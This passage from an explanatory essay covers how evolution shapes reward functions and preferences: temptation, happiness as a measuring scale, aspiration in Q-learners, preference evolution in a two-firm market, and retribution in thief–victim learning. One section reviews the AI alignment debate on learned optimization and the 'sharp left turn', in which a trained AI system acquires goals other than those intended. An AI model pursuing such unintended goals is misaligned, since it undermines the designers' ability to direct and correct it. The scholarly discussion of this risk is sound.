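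A second adjustment solves this problem. The agent can feel displeasure when it passes up food that it can see or smell. This displeasure affects whether it eats the food, but not whether it goes hunting.

In a numerical example, an agent that doesn't eat has a 1/2 chance of breeding, but again has only a random hint about this. If it eats, its chance averages 9/16, whether it has to hunt for a steak or already has one in front of it. This chance varies between 1/8 and 1 for the hunt, but only between 3/8 and 3/4 for the steak at hand. The agent observes it correctly each time, which is more useful for the hunt because the chance varies more there. The best design is a pleasure of 1/8 from eating and a displeasure of 1/4 from leaving a visible steak uneaten. Suppose this agent believes that eating a steak would lower its chance of breeding by 0.3. It won't hunt for one, because the pleasure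 of eating is only 1/8. But it will eat a steak that is in front of it, because the pleasure and the avoided displeasure add up to 3/8.

An agent like this has problems with self-control. It may choose to eat at home, where the steak is in the freezer, because it would give in at a steakhouse. It may avoid the steakhouse even when it is certain that it would order a salad, because seeing other people's steaks would make the salad less enjoyable. Similarly, people find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the cupboard, although they could eat them almost as soon in either case. The common alternative explanation for self-control problems, that people give too much weight to the present, does not easily explain this difference.

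Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar argument to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one in a thousand people who cross it, and the other 999 notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but most people who wrongly think the mushroom is safe will find out and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. A fear that persists even when a person believes there is no danger is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

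The evidence for this account is mostly familiar experience. The prediction that people feel tempted by what is in front of them depends on assuming that they are better at judging how to get food than whether to eat it, and that nearby food stimulates the senses more reliably. Both assumptions are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either. It also includes a counterexample in which the agent's information is less useful for the visible option, yet that option needs no bias in its favor.

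### Happiness as a measuring scale

A steak can also please someone less because they had one yesterday, or because a neighbour has a bigger one. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) explains both effects by treating happiness as a measuring instrument. In the model, a forager looks for fruit in the place where its expected happiness is highest. The amount it finds depends partly on luck, and its happiness depends on that amount. Its brain can't produce happiness below 0 or above 1, and can't tell two places apart if their expected happiness differs too little.

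Suppose the forager can't notice differences in happiness under 0.1, and ignore luck for now. If its happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, each fruit adds 0.01, so it can only tell options apart if they differ by at least 10 fruits. If its happiness instead rises evenly from 0 at 60 fruits to 1 at 80, each fruit adds 0.05, so it can tell apart options that differ by only 2 fruits. All outcomes below 60 now feel equally bad and all outcomes above 80 equally good, but this does no harm while the available options lie between 60 and 80.

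The result depends on both limits. If happiness had no upper or lower bound, it could rise steeply across all amounts of fruit. If the forager noticed every difference in happiness, any scale on which more fruit meant more happiness would lead it to the best option.

When luck also affects the harvest, the best happiness scale is even more extreme. Large harvests are more likely under the best option than under a slightly worse one, and small harvests are less likely, with a crossover point between the two averages. The gap in expected happiness between the options is largest if every harvest above the crossover gives a happiness of 1 and every harvest below it gives 0. For example, if harvests vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5, a step from 0 to 1 at a harvest of 70 lets the forager tell an average of 70 from an average of about 68.7. As the forager's senses become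 sharper, the best position for the step approaches the expected harvest from its best option. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker note that the scale becomes a smooth S-shaped curve if extreme feelings themselves burden the body.

The step has to move when the forager's prospects change. If a forager with a step at 70 moved to a valley where the options yield 150 or 160 fruits, it would almost always feel a happiness of 1 and couldn't tell the options apart. If its prospects follow last season's harvest, that harvest is the best benchmark, so the forager habituates. If all foragers share good and bad seasons, comparing a forager's harvest with its neighbours' removes the effect of the weather and leaves a better measure of its own choices.

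The two effects can combine, so that a forager gets used to its neighbours' success as well as its own. In one version of the model, the benchmark is the forager's own last harvest plus the change in its neighbours' average. Suppose the forager always gathers 50 fruits, and its neighbours go from 60 to 70. Its benchmark rises to 50 + 10 = 60, and it will probably feel worse. The next season the neighbours gather 70 again, so the benchmark falls back to 50.

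Happiness of this kind is a poor measure of lifetime fitness. A forager that averages 50 fruits and one that averages 150 are equally happy on average, because each compares its harvest with its own prospects. But in each season the option with the most expected fruit still brings the most expected happiness, so the reward still ranks an individual's choices by fitness.

A forager that foresaw its own habituation could gather less now to make its later benchmark easier to beat. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that evolution can reduce this problem by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience afterwards. This would explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2023), in *Adaptive utility*, propose a simple mechanism that adjusts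 utility to the rewards on offer as they arrive and eventually minimises errors. The models show that habituation can be useful to an agent with imprecise senses. They are weaker evidence that habituation evolved for this reason, because their designers already knew that people habituate and built them to explain it.

### Learners that habituate and compare

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether these feelings can also help an agent learn. They used Q-learners of the kind that lived in the Hungry-Thirsty world and gave them the reward

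w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q(s, a)) + w₃ (r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward, which is 1 at the food, −1 at poison and 0 elsewhere. The second term compares r with what the agent expected from its action, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that produced the most objective reward over a lifetime. The table shows average totals for the best agents of each type.

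| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random place after each visit to the food (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Random moves as above, on a larger grid (12,500 steps) | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

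The aspiration level encourages exploration in the same way as the hunger penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty world, and both help only because the agents are still learning.

Aspirations also help an agent leave a place that no longer provides food. Suppose an agent stays at a food site and receives a reward of 1 per visit, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. It comes to value the site at 100. Subtracting an aspiration level of 0.95 from each reward lowers that value to 5. If the food then disappears, the agent without an aspiration level needs nearly 700 unrewarded visits to halve its estimate, while the estimate of the agent with one falls to zero in about 50.

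The benefit of expectations is harder to interpret. Subtracting w₂Q(s, a) from the reward is the same as dividing the rewards and the discount factor by 1 + w₂ and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + w₂. The best agent in the third world had a w₂ of 0.1, which lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and acknowledge that they didn't study how it interacts with expectations. A more short-sighted agent without habituation might therefore have done as well.

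They treat the agent's reward at each moment as its happiness, which they acknowledge is a simplification. By this definition, happy agents often did badly. With an aspiration level below zero, an agent is content in places without food and may never find any. In another experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The best agent, which raised its aspiration at every step, earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for an agent whose reward depended only on the payoffs. However, the best agent's happiness kept falling. When the ten options were almost equally good, comparison made agents unhappy without improving their choices.

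These agents can detect differences of any size, so the learning benefit is separate from the one in Rayo and Becker's model. The experiments don't test envy, however, because the designers set the aspiration level and the agents never saw how others were doing.

### When the environment changes faster than the reward

Samuelson and Swinkels stress that temptation in their model helps the agent reproduce in the environment where it evolved, and is not a leftover from an environment that no longer exists. They note that some appetites have a different explanation, such as the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter.

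A theorem by Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, helps separate the two cases. They assume that an individual knows local conditions but does not know some facts that have held throughout its species' history. Under certain conditions, the individual will still make the best choice if its utility is fitness plus a correction that depends on what it does.

For example, suppose an animal needs 5 units of fat to survive the winter, but estimates from what it can see that it needs 3. Its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. If it gets an extra reward of 4 per unit of fat, it maximises −(x − 3)² + 4x, where x is the amount of fat, so it puts on 5 units. By its own estimate, it sacrifices fitness for the pleasure of eating. But selection favours the extra reward because it corrects the animal's low estimate.

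Now suppose winters become mild and 3 units really are enough. The animal still puts on 5, so its fitness is 4 lower than it could be. Selection never favoured this loss, which arises because the reward lags behind the environment. Animals with a weaker appetite now leave more young, so if the difference is heritable and winters stay mild, the appetite should shrink over the generations. A bias that selection favours would instead last as long as the environment stayed the same.

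The human taste for sugar is a likely case of lag. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishing food when sugar came mostly in fruit and honey, and food was often scarce. Sugar is now cheap and plentiful enough for people to damage their health by eating it. Contraception has similarly weakened the link between the desire for sex and having children. Sex used to lead to births often enough even without a desire for children. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, so selection has had little time to respond.

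Rayo and Robson cite the fall in fertility as incomes rose as striking evidence that people trade offspring for other goods. It is harder to say how much of that fall happened because evolved preferences lag behind modern conditions. Some parents may have fewer children to provide better for each one, which need not reduce their number of descendants in the long run.

### The dispute over what human drives show about AI

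These mismatches also matter to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warn that training may select a system by one measure while the system acquires a different goal. They illustrate this with human evolution, which selected humans for inclusive fitness, although humans rarely care how common their genes are and some use their intelligence to avoid having children. They also explain why training may favor a simpler goal. A baby that cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe is bad for reproduction, whereas a baby that dislikes pain has a much easier problem. Samuelson and Swinkels explain people's enjoyment of food in a similar way.

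Quintin Pope disputes the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope argues that human abilities rose suddenly because evolution shaped only the brain's rewards and learning rules, and most of what each person learned was lost at death until culture could pass it on. Abilities then grew far faster than genes could change. AI training directly adjusts the system that acts, so there is no similar loss of learning whose end could cause a sudden jump. He also denies that a love of ice cream shows an old goal failing in a new setting. In his view, modern people learn to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so AI developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

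The best reply is that developers can't always tell which behaviour they are rewarding. They reward what they can measure, and a system may learn a goal that matches the measure in training but not afterwards. Pope's objection weakens evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in abilities, but it doesn't settle whether training can produce unintended goals, the possibility Hubinger and colleagues used the example to illustrate. Pope also accepts that AI could improve very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

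Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He argues that if the goal was to spread human genes, evolution succeeded spectacularly, because there are now about eight billion humans and far fewer of any other ape. In his view, the desires evolution gave people were close enough to that goal, even after the human brain became powerful.

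One can reply that a large population shows the desires worked well in past conditions, but doesn't show that people would protect their genes if following those desires no longer led to reproduction. Contraception is an early test of this, and birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries. Cannell's point still has some force, because most people still want children, and any population decline so far is small compared with the earlier growth.

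In 2024, Eli Tyre suggested that evolution may have aligned humans well to social status instead of genetic fitness. Ancestral humans had a concept of status, so selection could attach a desire to it, but they had no concept of genetic fitness. People pursue status inventively in settings their ancestors never encountered, which suggests that evolution can instil flexible goals as well as simple pleasures. But status is only a means to reproduction, and someone who gives up having children for a prestigious career gains status but reduces their fitness.

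## Two competing firms: when it pays to be known to want something else

The steak eater in the last section gains from a bias because it misjudges its own chances. A player that judges everything correctly can also gain from a bias if others know about it. The agent in the first section, for example, enjoyed fighting, so its neighbours left its food alone. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that committing to an action can benefit a player even if the action looks contrary to its interests. An inherited taste can serve as such a commitment, depending on what other players can find out about it.

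### The indirect evolutionary approach

In classic evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit what they do. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari let them inherit what they want instead, and their method became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. It has three steps:

1. Each individual inherits a utility function, which may differ from its material payoff.
2. Individuals meet and play a game. Each chooses the action that is best by its own utility function, given what the other does. A pair of actions in which each is best against the other is called a Nash equilibrium.
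3. The actions determine the material payoffs, and types with a higher average material payoff become more common.

The utility function plays the role that the reward function played in earlier sections, but these players don't have to learn. In most of the models they go straight to equilibrium. As Herold (2003) explains in *Carrot or Stick?*, utility matters only because it determines actions, and evolutionary success depends on the material payoffs alone.

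### A market with two firms

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so firm 1's profit is

π₁ = x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two outputs. Profit is the material payoff here, so the types of firm that earn more multiply.

For a given x₂, firm 1's profit is highest at x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2, where its derivative with respect to x₁, 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, is zero. Firm 2 follows the same rule with the two outputs swapped. Both rules hold only if each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

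Now let firm 1 inherit a liking for production, worth 3 per unit to it. It maximises π₁ + 3x₁, so its rule becomes x₁ = (15 − x₂)/2. If firm 2 knows this and adjusts, substituting its rule into firm 1's gives x₁ = 4.5 + x₁/4, so firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. The price falls to 3. Firm 1's profit is 18 and firm 2's is 9, so firm 1 earns more than it did when it maximised profit alone.

If firm 2 doesn't know about the liking, it keeps producing 4. Firm 1 then produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and firm 1 earns only 13.75. So the liking helps firm 1 only because firm 2 cuts its output in response.

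Firm 2's descendants can evolve a liking for production too. If the firms have known bonuses of t₁ and t₂ per unit, the same substitution gives

x₁ = (12 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3 and price = (12 − t₁ − t₂)/3,

and firm 1's profit is the product of the two. Its derivative with respect to t₁ is zero when 12 − 4t₁ − t₂ = 0, so the most profitable bonus is t₁ = (12 − t₂)/4. Against an unbiased rival that is 3, the figure used above. Against a rival with a bonus of 3 it is 2.25, and against one with 2.25 it is about 2.44. The process settles where both have the same bonus t and t = (12 − t)/4, which gives t = 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 at a price of 2.4 and earns 11.52.

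| Bonus of firm 1 and firm 2 | Does the rival know? | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Yes | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and 0 | Yes | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 3 and 0 | No | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 and 10 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | Yes | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| 0 and 2.4 | Yes | 3.2 and 5.6 | 10.24 and 17.92 |

Two unbiased firms would each earn 16, but evolution leads to a population of biased firms that each earn 11.52. The population can't easily return to being unbiased, because a single firm that loses its bias earns only 10.24, as the last row shows.

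The game comes from Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. They give each player the payoff (α − bx_j − x_i)x_i, where x_i is its own action, x_j is the other's, and b measures how much the other's action hurts it. They prove that if the starting population includes every bonus in a suitable range, the whole population converges to a bonus of

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

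Their proof assumes b is strictly between −1 and 1. The market above, with α = 12 and b = 1, is at the boundary of that range, and the formula again gives 2.4. If b is zero, the players don't affect each other and the stable bonus is zero.

Heifetz and colleagues interpret the bonus as overconfidence. A firm with a bonus of 3 behaves exactly like one that wants only profit but wrongly believes the price is 15 minus total output, so selection could favour the mistaken belief as easily as the bonus. Companies can also create such a bias by contract. Alger and Weibull (2013) note in *Homo Moralis* that a manager in this kind of market earns the firm more profit if the contract rewards sales as well as profits, provided the rival's manager knows the contract.

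### Why a small known bias almost always pays

The market's reward for aggression is an example of a more general result. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some nonzero bias gives a player a higher material payoff than no bias, if the other player is unbiased and knows about the bias.

The market shows why. A bonus of t that the rival doesn't know about changes firm 1's profit from 16 to

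16 − t²/4.

If the rival does know, profit becomes

16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9.

With a bonus of 0.1, the hidden bias costs firm 1 0.0025 and the known bias gains it about 0.13. An unbiased firm is already at the top of its profit curve, which is flat there, so a slight change in its own output costs almost nothing. A known bias also changes the rival's output, which isn't at the level best for firm 1, so even a slight change in it affects firm 1's profit. The benefit grows in proportion to the bias and the cost grows with its square, so a small enough known bias in the right direction raises firm 1's profit.

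The theorem requires smooth payoffs and actions that can vary continuously, such as output or effort. The equilibrium must not be at the edge of the players' range of actions or have other equilibria right next to it. If a player can only cooperate or defect, a slight liking for cooperation may not change its choice, so the rival has nothing to respond to. Infinitely repeated games usually have so many equilibria that the theory can't predict which one a small bias would lead to.

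The theorem establishes only that selection won't bring the population to pure payoff maximisation. Which bias evolves depends on the game. In the market, more output by one firm hurts the other and makes it cut back, so a firm gains by being known as eager to produce. Suppose instead that two partners' efforts help each other and each works harder if the other does. This corresponds to a negative b in the formula, and with α = 12 and b = −0.5 the stable bonus is about 1.1. A liking for work evolves here too, but it raises both partners' payoffs, from 64 to about 66.6.

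### The same market with other biases

The figure of 11.52 also depends on mutations changing only how much a firm likes to produce. They could instead change how much it cares about its rival's profit. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, summarises earlier work by Bester, Güth and Possajennikov on a class of games that includes this market. In these games, the stable weight on the other player's payoff is κ/(2 − κ), where κ is the effect of the other player's action. Here κ is −1, so the stable weight is −1/3.

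A firm with this weight is spiteful and would give up a dollar to make its rival lose more than three. Two such firms produce 4.5 units each and earn 13.5 each, less than unbiased firms but more than firms with a bonus for production. A spiteful firm cuts its output by only a third of a unit when its rival adds one, while a firm with the bonus cuts by half a unit. The rival therefore gains less by being known as aggressive, and the escalation stops sooner.

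The prediction changes again if mutation can produce any utility function. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied games with finitely many actions in which players see each other's preferences. They found that a stable population must be efficient, meaning that its members couldn't all do better by behaving differently. Suppose firms can choose only from a list of outputs that includes 3 and 4.8, and everyone has a bonus of 2.4. A mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes can produce 4.8 against the others, earning 11.52 as they do, and 3 against its own kind, earning 18. Such mutants spread, through what researchers call the secret handshake.

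So the same market, when firms can see each other's preferences, could end up with profits of 11.52, 13.5 or 18, depending on which mutants appear. The argument that a firm can benefit from a known bias is strong, but this dependence on mutation makes predictions of a particular bias much weaker.

### When preferences are hidden

If rivals can't observe a firm's preferences, selection again favors the default, a preference for one's own material payoff. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that when preferences are hidden, this default is globally stable in a large set of environments, so selection leads back to it from any starting mix. They also found that it can be unstable when players interact in subgroups and know each other's preferences.

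In a population where every firm has a bonus of 2.4 and produces 4.8, a single unbiased firm would earn 10.24 if its rivals knew it was unbiased, because they would expand to 5.6. If they don't know, they keep producing 4.8. The unbiased firm then produces (12 − 4.8)/2 = 3.6 and earns 12.96, more than the 11.52 the others earn. Unbiased firms multiply, and total output falls until each firm produces 4 again.

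When preferences are hidden, the proof from the first section applies, because a hidden preference can't change how others behave. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a closely related result for finite games in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Their result concerns behaviour, so it allows odd preferences that lead to the same actions.

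### How much the rival has to know

Few real players are either transparent or completely opaque. Suppose the rival recognises firm 1's bonus in one encounter out of ten, and firm 1 can tell when it does. In the other nine, the rival produces 4. Averaging the two profit formulas above gives a best bonus of about 0.27 instead of 3, which raises average profit by only about 0.02. Occasional recognition is therefore enough to favour a bias, but only a small one.

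Heifetz and colleagues reached similar conclusions for preferences that are visible only in some encounters, and for players who see each other's preferences with random error. They limited the size of the error, which matters because players can then tell a sufficiently biased rival from an unbiased one.

The rival may not need to see the preference. In this type of game, players who respond to each other's last move end up at the equilibrium they would have reached with full knowledge. Suppose each firm chooses its best output given what the other produced last season. When firm 1 acquires its bonus of 3, it produces 5.5 and earns 13.75 in the first season. In the second, firm 2 cuts back to 3.25 and firm 1 earns about 17.9. By the end of the third season, firm 1 has earned more in total than it would have without the bonus. The result for hidden preferences therefore applies better to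 brief encounters between strangers than to neighbours who meet every day.

Herold found that even knowledge about a group can be enough. In one of his models, first movers decide whether to help a partner, who can then return the favour at a loss. First movers don't know whether their own partner returns favours, but they know how many people in the group do. Suppose they lose 2 by helping, gain 5 if the favour is returned, and have ten potential partners. They then help only if at least five of the ten return favours. The fifth person to return favours therefore benefits, because first movers become willing to help the group. If five others already return favours, one more only loses by doing so, because first movers would have helped anyway. Herold shows that people who return favours can therefore invade a selfish population but can't replace it entirely.

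When preferences are known, a commitment to harm can also evolve. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, argues that an inherited incentive to return harm can be evolutionarily stable, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

### Hidden preferences when like meets like

The result for hidden preferences also assumes that players meet at random. Alger and Weibull dropped this assumption. In their model, preferences are still hidden, but individuals may be more likely to meet others of their own type, for instance because relatives live close together or people learn their values from neighbours.

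They measure this tendency by an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a member of the majority meets a majority partner minus the probability that a mutant does, when mutants are very rare. Majority members then almost always meet their own type, so σ is the probability that a mutant meets another mutant. With random matching σ is 0, and between siblings it is 1/2, the same as their relatedness.

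Write π(x, y) for the material payoff of someone who does x while the partner does y. A rare mutant that does x in a population where everyone else does y earns on average

(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x).

The second term is there because the mutant sometimes meets another mutant that behaves as it does. A population is safe from invasion if its members already behave in the way that makes this expression as large as possible. Alger and Weibull show that selection leads to individuals whose own utility function has this form,

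u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), with κ = σ.

Alger and Weibull call anyone with such a utility function *homo moralis*, and they call κ the degree of morality. The first part of the function is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the individual would get if everyone did the same, which they compare to Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. If σ is 0, the moral part disappears, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo.

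In the market, two firms of this kind each produce 12/(3 + κ). Purely selfish firms therefore produce 4 each, and purely moral firms produce 3 each, which maximises their joint profit. With κ at 1/2, each firm produces about 3.43 and earns about 17.6. Selfish firms lose here because a rare mutant that produces less can earn more on average. Suppose the mutant produces 3.5 and all other firms produce 4. The mutant earns 15.75 against a selfish firm and 17.5 against another mutant. If half its encounters are with other mutants, it averages 16.6, while the selfish majority earns 16.

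Morality in this sense differs from altruism. Suppose a rival is certain to produce 6. A firm that cares about the rival's profit as much as its own would produce nothing, because 6 units already maximise their combined profit. A fully moral firm would still produce 3, because that is the best output if both firms choose it. Two competing firms that share one of these motives to the same degree produce the same outputs whether the motive is altruism or morality, so observing them wouldn't tell us which one they have.

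*Homo moralis* is closer to the default than it first seems. Its utility differs from its own material payoff, but with κ = σ it equals the average payoff of a rare type that behaves as it does, and that average determines whether the type spreads. Like the help for kin discussed earlier, its behavior can lower personal payoff without lowering inclusive fitness. The liking for production, however, doesn't become a measure of fitness even when relatives are counted, and it raises a firm's payoff only through its effect on the rival.

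### Preferences that can be faked

A known bias is profitable, so pretending to have one is too. Suppose an unbiased firm convinces its rival that it has a bonus of 3. The rival cuts back to 3 units. The pretender then produces 4.5, the best output against 3, and earns 20.25. A firm that really has the bonus earns only 18, because the bonus leads it to produce 6. If pretending costs nothing, pretenders should replace the truly biased firms. If rivals stopped believing claims of a bonus, they would go back to producing 4, and a firm with a true bonus of 3 would again earn 13.75.

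DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that players often have an incentive to send deceptive signals. They assume that players know each other's preferences, partly because earlier work shows that players who interact repeatedly can learn them under certain conditions. Heifetz and colleagues address deception in another way, with a model in which the penalty for a signal grows with its distance from the truth, and a bias still evolves. Faking a flushed face or a trembling voice may carry such a penalty, but whether the penalty is large enough is an empirical question that these models leave open.

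A rival that responds only to actual output is harder to fool, since a firm has to produce 6 units to be treated as a firm that produces 6. But an unbiased firm could deliberately produce 6 units too.

### Committing to an action instead of a preference

A more basic objection is that a firm that always produces the same amount is committed to it regardless of what the firm wants, and a known bias gives its rival no advantage. If firm 2 always produces 4, firm 1 can earn at most 16, and any bias that makes firm 1 produce an amount other than 4 lowers its profit.

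Most models of the indirect approach exclude such stubborn players because they assume that everyone responds optimally to everyone else. DiGiovanni and colleagues allow the population to contain them as "behavioral" players, who take one fixed action against everyone. It can also contain "rational" players, who put some weight on the other player's payoff and respond to whomever they meet.

They prove that neither kind is then uniquely stable. In the market, a population of firms that always produce 4 resists invasion, but unbiased rational firms can drift in because they also produce 4 and earn the same. A population of rational firms with the stable level of spite resists invasion too, but firms that always produce 4.5 can drift in because they also earn 13.5 against everyone they meet. The earlier models therefore can't explain why evolution should be expected to produce other-regarding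 preferences such as altruism and spite.

### What a strategy costs to run

DiGiovanni and colleagues then add the cost of thinking. In a single game, this puts players with preferences at a further disadvantage, because a rational player has to work out a response to each opponent, while a behavioral player just acts. If rationality carries any extra cost, however small, the only stable strategy is to play the ordinary equilibrium action every time. Firms that always produce 4.5 would displace the spiteful firms, because they earn the same profits without the cost of thinking. But once every firm always produces 4.5, none adjusts its output to its rival's, and a firm that produces 3.75 earns 14.06, compared with the 13.5 that the others earn against each other. Output keeps changing in this way until every firm produces 4, the ordinary equilibrium amount.

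The result can reverse when players face more than one kind of game. To do well in all of them, a behavioral player needs a separate action for each game, while a rational player can use the same preference in every game and work out what to do. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize a behavioral player for each distinct action it stores, and a rational player once for its preference, plus a small fixed amount for being rational.

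In the simulations, populations of ten players faced two games for 30 rounds. In most rounds, a player switched to the best strategy against a randomly chosen member of the population. In one series, players barely affected each other in one game, while the strength of their effect on each other in the second game varied. When that effect was strong, rational players took over. They evolved altruism if players' actions helped each other and spite if the actions harmed each other. When the effect was weak, the evolved preference was close to selfish, and in one case the population used a single fixed action for both games.

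The mix of games also mattered. When half the games had helpful effects and half had equally strong harmful ones, the population ended up somewhat altruistic. But when strongly harmful games were combined with weakly helpful ones, the population became spiteful even if only about one game in ten was harmful. Because the same preference applies in every game, it is a compromise, and it may be too altruistic or too spiteful for any particular game.

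These simulations give reasonable support to the idea that preferences can survive the objection about commitment, but they don't show that real thinking carries penalties of the right size. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty per stored item at roughly the smallest value that made rational players win. It was 100 to 200 times the fixed penalty for rationality, a ratio they concede might look unrealistic. They reply that a player has to develop rationality only once, whereas it has to learn a separate habit for every situation and recognise when to use it. The penalty per item was small relative to payoffs, at about half a percent of what two unbiased players earn in the game where they barely affect each other. They suggest the model might also apply to reinforcement learning agents that train together, because training often penalises complicated strategies.

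They use the same idea against the secret handshake. A mutant that produces 4 against ordinary firms and 3 against its own kind has to tell the two apart, so its strategy should cost more than always producing 4. When such mutants are very rare, they pay this cost and almost never meet each other, so they die out.

That protection is weak if the cost is small. Two of these mutants earn 18 each when they meet, 2 more than other firms, so a cost of 0.02 is worth paying once they make up more than 1% of the population. In a small population, they could pass that share by chance. A tendency to meet each other could also help them spread.

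## A thief and a victim who both learn: how a taste for retribution can evolve

In most models of competing firms, the players knew each other's preferences and went straight to equilibrium. Animals and people usually have to learn from experience how a neighbour will respond. MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated agents that learn this way and can steal and retaliate against thieves. The agents evolved a taste for retribution, so their rewards departed from fitness. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, then analysed why one side of such a conflict should evolve to be stubborn while the other stays flexible.

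### The game

Morris and colleagues use an N-round game with two roles, a thief and a victim. In each round, the thief can steal an amount s from the victim. The victim can then punish the thief, in which case the victim loses c and the thief loses p. Since p is larger than s, a thief that steals and is punished ends up worse off than if it had not stolen.

With invented numbers, suppose s is 2, c is 1 and p is 3, and the same two players meet for 100 rounds.

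| What happens in a round | Thief's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without punishment | 2 | −2 |
| Theft with punishment | −1 | −3 |

Once the thief has stolen, a victim that punishes loses 3 in that round instead of 2. Punishing can benefit the victim only in later rounds, if the thief responds by stealing less.

### What evolved

MacGlashan and colleagues' agents learn by Q-learning, like those in the Hungry-Thirsty world. They reproduce in proportion to their objective rewards, which are the game's material payoffs, but they learn from a subjective reward function that they inherit and that evolves by natural selection. If the default were right for these agents, the subjective rewards would have stayed equal to the objective ones.

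Instead, the agents typically evolved a bias to punish thieves that was so strong they could not unlearn it. They also typically evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they could quickly learn to overcome it. A thief could therefore still exploit a victim that didn't punish.

MacGlashan and colleagues found a qualitatively similar pattern in an experiment with people, who were flexible about theft but resolute about punishment. This is encouraging for the model, but it doesn't show that the people had inherited a taste for retribution, because they could also have learned from their society that thieves deserve punishment.

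### Why an unbiased victim gives in

A simple learning rule shows what goes wrong for a victim whose reward equals its payoff. Suppose the thief estimates the immediate payoff from stealing, and the victim estimates the immediate payoff from punishing, each compared with doing nothing. After each attempt, the player moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards what it just received. It takes the action as long as its estimate is above zero.

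The victim begins with an estimate of 0.6 for punishing, so at first it retaliates. Each punishment brings −1, which lowers the estimate, first to 0.44 and then to 0.30. After the fifth punishment the estimate is below zero, and the victim stops punishing.

The thief begins with an estimate of 1.8 for stealing, perhaps because most of its earlier thefts went unpunished. Each punished theft brings the thief −1, so its estimate also falls, but it would turn negative only after the tenth punishment. The victim stops punishing after five. Every later theft brings the thief 2, so its estimate rises again and it steals in all of the remaining 95 rounds. The victim loses 5 × 3 + 95 × 2 = 205.

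If the victim had kept punishing for five more rounds, the thief would have stopped, and the victim would have lost only 10 × 3 = 30. The victim loses 10 in total by punishing ten times, but this prevents 90 thefts that would have taken 180 from it, so punishing leaves the victim much better off. The victim can't learn this from experience, because the benefit first appears in round 11 and the victim has stopped punishing by round 6.

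If the victim has a taste for retribution worth 1.5 per punishment, each punishment feels like 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, and the estimate settles at 0.5 instead of −1. This victim never stops punishing, so the thief gives up after ten thefts. Any taste worth more than the 1 point lost by punishing has the same effect. The biased victim has a less accurate reward than the unbiased one but ends up 175 points better off.

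The same arithmetic suggests that the bias against theft stayed weak because a mild distaste for stealing helps the thief only a little, while a strong one loses it many points. If stealing feels 0.5 worse to the thief than its payoff, a thief facing a victim that always punishes gives up after eight thefts instead of ten and loses 2 fewer points. Against a victim that never punishes, stealing still feels like 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the thief carries on and collects its full 200 points. A distaste of more than 2 would make even unpunished theft unpleasant, and the thief would learn to pass up those 200 points.

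### A bias in reward and a bias in belief

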